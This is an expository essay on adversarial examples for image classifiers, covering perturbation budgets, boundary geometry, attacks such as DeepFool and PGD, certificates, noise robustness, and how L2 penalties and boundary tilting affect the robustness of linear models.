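### How large a budget of 0.5 is

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common limit on the L2 length of a perturbation is $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) gives for a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly, changes each number by $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or 2.3 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale.

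*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) uses a budget of 3 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is about 2 steps per number, slightly less than on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can put the whole CIFAR-10 budget into one pixel, which changes each of its three colour values by 0.29, or 74 steps, and leaves a visible speck. The other common measure, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single number, and its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps. This limit rules out the speck but allows all 3,072 numbers to change by 8 steps at once, which gives an L2 length of 1.74 and exceeds the L2 budget.

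Neither norm matches human perception. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 96 numbers by 1. This change has an L2 length of 9.8, almost twenty times the budget, although the picture still shows the same thing. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, call imperceptible change "genuinely hard to formalize" and treat a small norm as a sufficient condition for it. People can't see changes below a certain length, but they may also miss or ignore many longer ones.

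### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how large a perturbation the attacker needs. The model computes a score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with score zero. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w\cdot\delta = -f(x)$.

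By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, so any perturbation that reaches the boundary has length at least $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. A perturbation parallel to $w$ achieves this minimum. The distance to the boundary and the perturbation that covers it are therefore

$$\text{dist}(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \delta^* = -\frac{w\cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

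Suppose that a linear model for CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 weights, each equal to $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and that an image has a score of 0.2. Then $\|w\|_2 = 0.554$, and the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has an L2 norm of $0.2/0.554 = 0.36$, which is within the budget of 0.5. This perturbation changes each number in the image by only 0.0065, less than two brightness steps. Each change lowers the score by 0.000065, and together they lower it to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this linear effect.

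With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the distance to the boundary with each rival class as the gap between the two scores, divided by the norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is how far the input must move to change the prediction. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class, because a class with a lower score may have weights that differ more from those of the predicted class.

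### Searching a neural network

A neural network has no single weight vector $w$, but close to an input its score is approximately linear:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each input coordinate when the network's weights are fixed. Replacing $w$ with this gradient gives an estimated distance to the boundary of $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. The estimate relies on the linear approximation, which may become inaccurate before $x+\delta$ reaches the boundary.

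DeepFool deals with this by repeating the calculation. It moves the input to the estimated boundary, computes a new gradient there, and moves again until the predicted class changes. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbations it found averaged 0.19% of the L2 length of the image. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 11.5%, they averaged 2.3%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that their method, DeepFool, may miss the smallest perturbation because it takes whichever step looks best at the time. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) confirms this with a geometric test. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbations generally don't.

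DeepFool looks for the shortest change that alters the prediction. With a fixed budget, an attacker can instead look for the highest loss inside the ball, a formulation that Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, applies to both linear and deep models. For a linear model the solution is to spend the whole budget along $w$, in the direction that hurts the correct class, which changes the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. For a network the standard method is projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the L2 ball it works as follows:

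1. Start at $\delta = 0$ or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input, at $x+\delta$.
3. Take a step of fixed length $\alpha$ in that direction: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
4. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$: $\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\delta/\|\delta\|_2$.
5. Return to step 2, until the prediction is wrong or the allotted steps run out.

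For images, an implementation also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The third step divides by $\|g\|_2$ because the loss can be almost flat where the model is confident, and an unnormalised step would then hardly move the input. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, a search that starts at the centre needs at least 25 steps to reach the edge of the ball. It can then move along the edge to find a point with a higher loss.

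The loss inside the ball can have several peaks, so gradient ascent could stop at a low one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports strong evidence that such methods still solve this maximisation problem reliably, and proposes PGD as the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information. That evidence comes from experiments on particular networks and may not hold for a model designed to resist gradient-based search.

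### Failed searches and certificates

When a search finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by running the model on it. A search that finds none may have missed one, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The *DeepFool* experiments show how much the choice of attack matters. On GoogLeNet, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues needed perturbations about 25 times as long as DeepFool's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-step method, which changes every number by the same amount and used one perturbation size for all images. Even so, anyone who relied on it alone would have thought the network far more robust than it was.

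Some defences make the attacker's search fail without removing any of the model's errors. For example, a model might round every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels to the next level and alter the prediction.

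*RobustBench* (2020) ranks published models by robust accuracy. It was a response to this kind of problem, and its introduction describes evaluation as error-prone and likely to overestimate robustness. It tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, some of which use no gradients. It also invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. For a linear classifier, the distance formula already provides one. If we can prove that a network's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then every perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/L$ leaves its prediction unchanged. We can't take $L$ from the gradient at $x$, because the score may change faster elsewhere within that radius.

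Suppose that the score is 2, the gradient at $x$ has length 1, and the best provable $L$ is 40. The distance to the nearest error is about 2 if estimated from the gradient, but the certificate rules out errors only within 2/40 = 0.05. If a search then finds an error at 0.6, the nearest error is between 0.05 and 0.6 away, and only a better proof or a better attack can narrow the range.

The share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the full perturbation budget is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Pinot and colleagues obtained such a bound for networks that add random noise to every input. On CIFAR-10, their models had a clean accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against L2 perturbations of size 0.5. Because the models' predictions are random, the guarantee applies to expected accuracy over the noise.

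### Why random noise of the same length does little

Camera sensor noise also changes the input, but in a random direction. Let $u$ be a random unit vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The squares of its components add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has expected value $1/d$. The squared component along $w$ has the same expected value because $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so that component typically has size $1/\sqrt d$.

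A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1/55. Random noise of length 0.5 typically moves the input only 0.009 along $w$, and half the time the movement is away from the boundary. In the example with weights of $\pm 0.01$, changing every number by 0.0065 lowered the score by 0.2 when the signs of the changes were chosen according to the weights. With random signs, the score typically changes by only 0.0036.

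Random noise usually reaches a flat boundary only when it is about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that does. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this for linear classifiers, up to constants that depend on how often the noise may succeed. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to networks whose boundaries between pairs of classes curve only slightly.

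An attacker with partial control can search for the best perturbation only within a randomly chosen $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. The shortest successful perturbation is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as it would be without this restriction. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is ten. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, purely random noise would have to be about 388 times as long as the unrestricted perturbation, so even a little control over the direction makes an attack much easier.

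Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, which classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images or ImageNet photographs. At $m = d/100$, the average ratio was between 4% and 10% above the predicted value of 10. This close agreement suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat around typical images, although the shortest perturbations were estimated using a search like DeepFool's.

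### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse. They asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often a model fails in noise. Image classifiers' mistakes on noisy pictures were known and unsurprising, but the small perturbations that fooled them seemed mysterious.

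Start with a correctly classified image $x$ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its numbers. The component of this noise along $w$ is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many numbers the image has. The noisy copy crosses a flat boundary if that component exceeds the distance to it, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-\text{dist}(x)/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

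$$\text{dist}(x) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the error rate $\mu$ is 1% and $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\mu) = -2.33$ and the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The formula for this distance doesn't include the number of dimensions $d$, but the noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt d$. In three dimensions that length is 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance. A linear model that misclassifies 1% of these noisy copies is therefore vulnerable to a perturbation of less than half the usual budget.

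Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each dataset, they used a network with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. The third CIFAR-10 network had undergone adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training inputs. For every test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which 1% of noisy copies were errors, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. (Computing the exact distance is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.)

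Most of the images lay close to the straight line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther from the images than predicted. Ford and colleagues concluded that small adversarial perturbations don't require any strange property of the decision boundary, because a model with the observed error rates in noise should have errors about that close to them.

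The fit is looser for single images than for the averages. Each point in the main plot is a median over 50 images, and the distances are upper estimates from a search that stopped at a distance of 1. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class then found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the prediction.

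For a CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081 and an error at 0.159. But their stated error rate of 0.21% at $\sigma = 0.04$ would give a prediction of 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so either the 0.21% or the 0.081 is probably a misprint.

The formula also suggests an easy test for defences. If a defence moves a nearly flat boundary farther from the inputs, it should also reduce errors on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including one that rounds pixel values. None reduced errors on noisy inputs.

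A model can fail this test and still resist small perturbations. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was more robust to small changes than an ordinary one, but its accuracy in noise of $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a highly curved decision boundary, because the network appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white before classifying the digit. Adversarial training also has mixed effects on robustness to other kinds of image corruption. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy across a set of common corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered accuracy under the strongest change of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

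If boundaries stay nearly flat, a model's errors can all be far from an input only if its error rate in noise is extremely low. To keep every error more than 5 away from an ImageNet photograph, a model would need an error rate below $10^{-15}$ at $\sigma = 0.6$, even though people can hardly see a change of length 5 in an image of that size. Training on noise doesn't produce error rates nearly this low. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

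### Later measurements with longer noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, looked at how rarely random testing reveals a nearby error. They proved that if an input is at distance $r$ from a flat boundary, a random perturbation from a ball of radius $\rho > r$ crosses it with probability at most

$$\frac12\Bigl(1 - \frac{r^2}{\rho^2}\Bigr)^{d/2}$$

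For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance, this is about one in ten million.

They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each test image whose predicted class an attack could change. The table gives the share of these images on which at least one random perturbation succeeded, with perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the shortest successful attack they had found. On the first three datasets, separate networks distinguished pairs of classes, and the figures are medians over those pairs.

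| Dataset | Images an attack could flip | Random, up to 2 times | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

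Noise of about the same length as the attack is nearly harmless, as expected from the geometry. At ten times that length, the flat-boundary formula gives far too low an error rate. By that formula, 2,000 tries per image should succeed on at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but the measured share was 40.6%. The boundaries may curve towards the image, or the attack may have missed the nearest errors. If those errors were about a third closer than the attack's estimate, a flat boundary would produce about the measured rate. The rate depends so steeply on distance that a network's results can lie fairly close to Ford and colleagues' line even when the network fails in noise thousands of times as often as it would with a flat boundary.

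The two groups also differ on whether training with noise helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors farther from the images on average, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that even large noise during training did little to reduce the share of images open to attack and lowered accuracy a lot. Both findings can be true, since an error can move farther from an image and still be within an attacker's reach.

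## How the penalty changes a linear classifier's robustness

Unlike training on noisy inputs, a complexity penalty changes only the weights, not the data. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the penalty's effect on robust accuracy exactly. Shrinking the weights and the intercept by the same factor has no effect, because the decision boundary does not move. The penalty can improve robust accuracy only if it also turns or moves the boundary.

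### An example with two features

Suppose two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, are equally likely and each input has two independent, normally distributed features. The first has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The second has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. The class means are $\pm\mu$ with $\mu = (1, 0.1)$, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.0025.

The first feature is large but noisy, and its sign alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time. The second is small, but its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

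Now fit ridge regression to the labels and predict the class from the sign of $w\cdot x$. (The intercept is zero by symmetry.) With unlimited data, the empirical risk equals the risk, and the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}(y - w\cdot x)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2 = 1 - 2\,w\cdot\mu + w^\top(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top)w + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $(\Sigma + \lambda I)\,w = (1 - w\cdot\mu)\,\mu$. The factor $1 - w\cdot\mu$ is a positive number, so it affects only the length of $w$. The direction is

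$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu = \left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda},\; \frac{0.1}{0.0025+\lambda}\right)$$

The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding noise of variance $\lambda$ to every feature. At $\lambda = 0.01$, this noise hardly matters for the first feature, whose variance is 1, but its variance is four times that of the second feature.

To find the accuracy, look at $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. It is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, by moving the input along $w$. Hence

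$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

Rescaling $w$ changes neither expression. The table uses a budget of 0.2, about a tenth of the distance between the two class means. The table's last column gives the distance from each class mean to the decision boundary.

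| $\lambda$ | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17, 6.67 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.35, 2.87 | 95.3% | 56.6% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.49 | 86.6% | 79.2% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.07 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 1.00 |

The unpenalised model has the highest clean accuracy possible for any classifier on this problem, linear or not, because the best rule for two normal classes with the same covariance is the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. It is also the most fragile model in the table. Overfitting does not cause this fragility, since the model was fitted to the whole distribution and not to a sample.

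The unpenalised model is accurate because it relies on the small feature. An attacker puts nearly all of the perturbation into this feature and moves it by 0.2, or four of its standard deviations. A typical value of 0.1 becomes $-0.1$, which is typical of the other class. A change of the same size in the first feature would turn a typical value of 1 into 0.8.

The first increase in the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by almost 48. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points and raises robust accuracy by about 23, while increasing it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.1. By then the model barely uses the second feature, and its errors come mostly from noise in the first. Robust accuracy peaks at 79.6%, near $\lambda = 0.21$, and falls to 79.1% as $\lambda$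 grows without limit.

The best penalty strength depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move inputs by at most 0.05, the unpenalised model has a robust accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 90.3%, 84.9% and 83.4% for the three penalised models. A budget this small can't cancel the reliable feature, so giving up that feature lowers robust accuracy.

### The linear explanation

The linear model in this example is vulnerable with only two inputs, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear models become vulnerable because they have so many. Suppose that an attacker may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, and that the weights have average size $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows in proportion to $n$, even though no single input changes by more than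 $\epsilon$.

In their simplest test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. The perturbation is large, with an L2 length of up to 7, but they pointed out that people can still read the digits.

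They also used the linear view to explain why different models make the same mistakes. If several networks resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, a perturbation that fools one should fool the others in the same way. They attacked a maxout network, a neural network built from linear pieces, and tested two simpler models on the altared images. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored examples, the rate was 54.3%.

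According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the linear explanation predicts that all linear classifiers should have adversarial examples and that the effect should get worse as the number of inputs increases. Counterexamples to both predictions already existed.

### Larger digits and half-white images

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument about $\epsilon m n$ leaves out the growth of the score $w\cdot x$. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as $n$ grows, the score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the ratio of $\epsilon m n$ to the score stays constant.

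They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51, and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine (SVM) had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. They needed perturbations of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels made the attack hardly any easier.

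Next, they constructed two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The smallest change that moves an image to the decision boundary turns the whole right half grey and has an L2 length of 35. A person would also place the resulting image between the two classes. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in high dimension isn't enough to produce adversarial examples.

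Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the attack on 3s and 7s resembles attacks on large networks. The perturbations that fool a linear model on these digits are plainly visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool a network on photographs look like faint random noise.

### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation is that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A flat boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary and still separate the same inputs, while passing very close to all of them.

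They measure the lean against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Its weights point straight from one class mean to the other. If $i$ and $j$ are the means of two equally large classes and $\theta$ is the angle between a classifier's weights and that line, the average distance of the training inputs from its boundary is

$$\tfrac12\,\|j - i\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

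where misclassified inputs count as negative. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive this by averaging the distances within each class. In the two-feature example, half the distance between the class means is 1.005. The angles for the four penalties are 83°, 77°, 41° and 6°, and the formula reproduces the last column of the table.

A large tilt can leave predictions almost unchanged. Tanay and Griffin give the case of normally distributed data with variance 1 along one direction and one millionth along another. Increasing the boundary's tilt along the second direction from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs, so the two classifiers would have nearly the same test accuracy. But the typical distance to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, so it falls to about a sixth of its original value.

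This shows that a badly tilted boundary can exist, but not why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting, which they demonstrated by returning to the half-white images. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images except by luck. An SVM with a suitable penalty did not fit most of the noise images; its training error was 2.2% and its weights were 3° from the nearest-centroid direction. Without a penalty, the SVM fitted every noise image, which brought training error to zero and tilted the weights by 87°. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool large networks.

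High dimension matters in this experiment because there are many more pixels than noise images, so a flat boundary can fit whatever labels those images have. It couldn't have done so with two pixels instead of 10,000. This role of dimension differs from the one described in the linear explanation.

### Varying the penalty on real digits

Tanay and Griffin then trained an SVM on the 3s and 7s with seven settings of the constant $C$, from 0.00001 (the strongest penalty) to 10 (the weakest). With the strongest penalty, the weight vector was 4° from the nearest-centroid direction. The angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of $C$ and reached 83° with the weakest penalty. At that angle, the average distance to the boundary is an eighth of its maximum.

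Test error was lowest at $C = 0.01$, in the middle of the range. As the penalty weakened to this level, the boundary tilted mainly along directions in which the digits vary a lot, which made the classifier more accurate. At the three weaker penalties, it tilted more and more along directions of low variance. Training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights came to look like random noise. A digit's mirror image across the boundary, which the model assigns to the opposite class with equal confidence, also moved closer to the original.

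Tanay and Griffin distinguish the two kinds of tilt. In the first, the tilt that shortens the distances also makes the classifier more accurate. In the second, the distances are shorter than necessary, and a stronger penalty would improve both accuracy and robustness. Going from $C = 10$ to $C = 0.01$ improves both. Strengthening the penalty further reduces accuracy, as any strengthening does in the two-feature example.

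Why does a strong penalty lead to the nearest-centroid direction? A strong penalty keeps the scores so small that the hinge loss is positive, and so equal to $1 - y(w\cdot x + b)$, for every training example, including those far from the boundary. If the classes are equally large, with $i$ the mean of class $-1$ and $j$ the mean of class $+1$, the objective becomes

$$1 - \tfrac12\,w\cdot(j - i) + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

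The minimum is at $w = (j-i)/(4\lambda)$, which points from one mean to the other. Ridge regression approaches the same direction as $\lambda$ grows, because $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu$ approaches $\mu/\lambda$. With a weak penalty, the weights can grow until every example even a small distance on the right side of the boundary adds nothing to the loss. Training then tilts the boundary to fit the few examples that are still misclassified.

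The simplified objective no longer contains the intercept $b$, so the data no longer fix the boundary midway between the classes. In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin repeat the experiment for every pair of digits with 81 penalties each, and they give this unfixed position as the reason why extreme penalties can produce very high training and test errors. The boundary then has the right direction but the wrong position. Their measure of average distance doesn't reflect this error, because moving the boundary toward one class moves it away from the other by the same amount.

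Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, added an L2 penalty to the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues. They set the starting weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, which is the direction a nearest-centroid classifier uses. Under the same attack, which changes each pixel by up to 0.25, the error rate was 59% instead of 99%. Error on ordinary images rose from 1.6% to 4%. Before any training, the starting weights gave an error rate of about 60% under attack and 5.2% on ordinary images, so nearly all the robustness was already present in the nearest-centroid direction.

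An error rate of 59% is still high, but the attack is strong. Galloway and colleagues show altered digits that are ambiguous to a human reader, such as an image of a 7 in which a faint 3 is visible. They also warn against judging a model by its error at one perturbation size, since a model can be tuned to do well on that test.

### When rescaling cancels the penalty

The penalty's effect depends on the units of the inputs. Many practitioners rescale features to equal variance before training. If we divide each feature in the two-feature example by its standard deviation within a class, both variances become 1 and the means become $\pm(1, 2)$. The ridge weights are then proportional to $(1, 2)$ for every $\lambda$. In the original units this is the direction $(1, 40)$, the same as without a penalty, so clean accuracy stays at 98.7% and robust accuracy at 9.0%.

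It is more common to divide by the standard deviation over both classes together. The penalty then has some effect, but even an unlimited $\lambda$ raises robust accuracy only to 32%. The attacker still measures distance in the original units, while in the penalty's rescaled units a small change in the second feature counts as a large one.

Tanay and Griffin found the same on the 3s and 7s. They rescaled the pixels to have equal variance and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than without rescaling, but the weights were 86° from the nearest-centroid direction. Changes to pixels at the edge of the image, which have nothing to do with the digit, could fool the model.

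The result was more extreme after whitening, which rescales whole directions of variation instead of single pixels. Test error was 1.5%, the angle was 90° to within rounding, and the distance to an adversarial example was around $10^{-18}$. The distance was this small partly because rounding errors had left a tiny variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it enormously. Tanay and Griffin note that not rescaling directions whose variance is below some minimum would prevent this.

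### What remains of the two accounts

The half-white images are a counterexample to the claim that linear behaviour in high dimension is sufficient for adversarial examples. The weaker claim, that a model can have them without complicated non-linear behaviour, is correct, as the two-feature example shows. Tanay and Griffin agree on this point, since their tilted boundaries are flat.

The number of input features can also matter more than the enlarged digits suggest, because enlarging an image only adds pixels that nearly copy their neighbours and gives the classifier no new evidence. Suppose the classifier instead has $n$ independent features, each with standard deviation 1 and mean $\pm m$, and weights them equally. Its clean accuracy is $\Phi(m\sqrt n)$, so holding accuracy at 97.7% requires $m = 2/\sqrt n$. An attacker can bring the average score to zero by shifting every feature by $m$,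 which is 0.07 standard deviations with 784 features and 0.01 with 40,000. The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues works here because the classifier combines many pieces of weak evidence. The perturbation's L2 length is 2 in both cases, but the typical distance between two inputs rises from about 40 to about 280, so the perturbation becomes smaller relative to that distance.

Extra inputs also protect against random noise, but not against an attacker. In the two-feature example, a random perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the unpenalised model's accuracy from 98.7% to about 73%. With 3,070 inputs added that carry no information about the class, a random perturbation of the same length leaves accuracy at 98.7%, but robust accuracy is still 9.0%.

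The geometry of tilting holds for any linear classifier, and the SVM experiments show convincingly that a weak penalty can cause tilting. But this doesn't show that adversarial examples in general are a symptom of overfitting. The unpenalised model in the two-feature example has the same 83° tilt as the most overfitted SVM, but it is the best possible classifier on clean inputs. Tanay and Griffin's theory allows for this, and they remark that the most accurate classifier may itself be strongly tilted on some problems, although it wasn't on their digits.

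The nearest-centroid classifier is not always the most robust either. Tanay and Griffin treat it as the classifier least affected by adversarial examples because it has the greatest average distance to the boundary. Robust accuracy, however, is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and lie farther from the boundary than the perturbation budget. In the two-feature example, this share is highest at a moderate penalty, where the classifier still gives some weight to the reliable feature.

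For neural networks, the evidence for and against the linear explanation is less clear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to calculate exactly how a network behaves along a straight line between two inputs. They report that a fundamental assumption of the linear explanation failed on several networks. Networks trained to resist perturbations were also much closer to linear around test images, which fits poorly with the view that linearity causes the weakness. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey of defences, concluded that no explanation was yet fully accepted.

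Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, trained a small network with one hidden layer to separate two normally distributed classes in the plane. Its boundary tilted along the direction in which the data varied least. Training on attacked inputs reduced the tilt, and stronger attacks reduced it more. They only conjecture that the same mechanism operates in image networks.

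Tanay and Griffin suspected that networks' adversarial examples also come from overfitting, and in 2018 they tested whether weight decay alone would help. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten digits with weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The stronger setting reduced test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling the network took larger perturbations, which also looked more meaningful. Goodfellow and colleagues instead applied an L1 penalty to the first layer of a maxout network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training error stayed above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. The two experiments used different penalties and networks, so they don't contradict each other. On deeper networks and harder images, however, Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay seemed to help less as the model became more non-linear.

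## What it means for a perturbed input to lie in the tail

The attack on the unpenalised two-feature model moves the second feature by four of its standard deviations, to a value that inputs of that class almost never take. This fits a popular explanation that adversarial examples arise when a small perturbation pushes the input into the tail of the distribution, where the model has seen few examples and its predictions are unreliable. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a review of 77 papers on how training data affect robustness, reports that adversarial examples are commonly found in low-density regions and that robust accuracy tends to be higher when the examples of a class lie close together.

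"In the tail" can mean at least four things, however:

- **Low density among all inputs.** The distribution of inputs from all classes together puts little probability near the perturbed input.
- **Low density within its own class.** Inputs with the original label rarely look like the perturbed input, although inputs with another label may.
- **A position off the data surface.** Ordinary inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and the perturbation moves the input away from it.
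- **Membership in a rare error region.** The perturbed input belongs to a set of inputs that the model misclassifies, but which turn up so seldom that a test set contains few or none.

A region can have low probability without having low density, because density is probability per unit of volume and the region may have little volume. In the earlier example of a model that errs on narrow strips, the inputs are spread evenly, so the density is the same on the strips as everywhere else.

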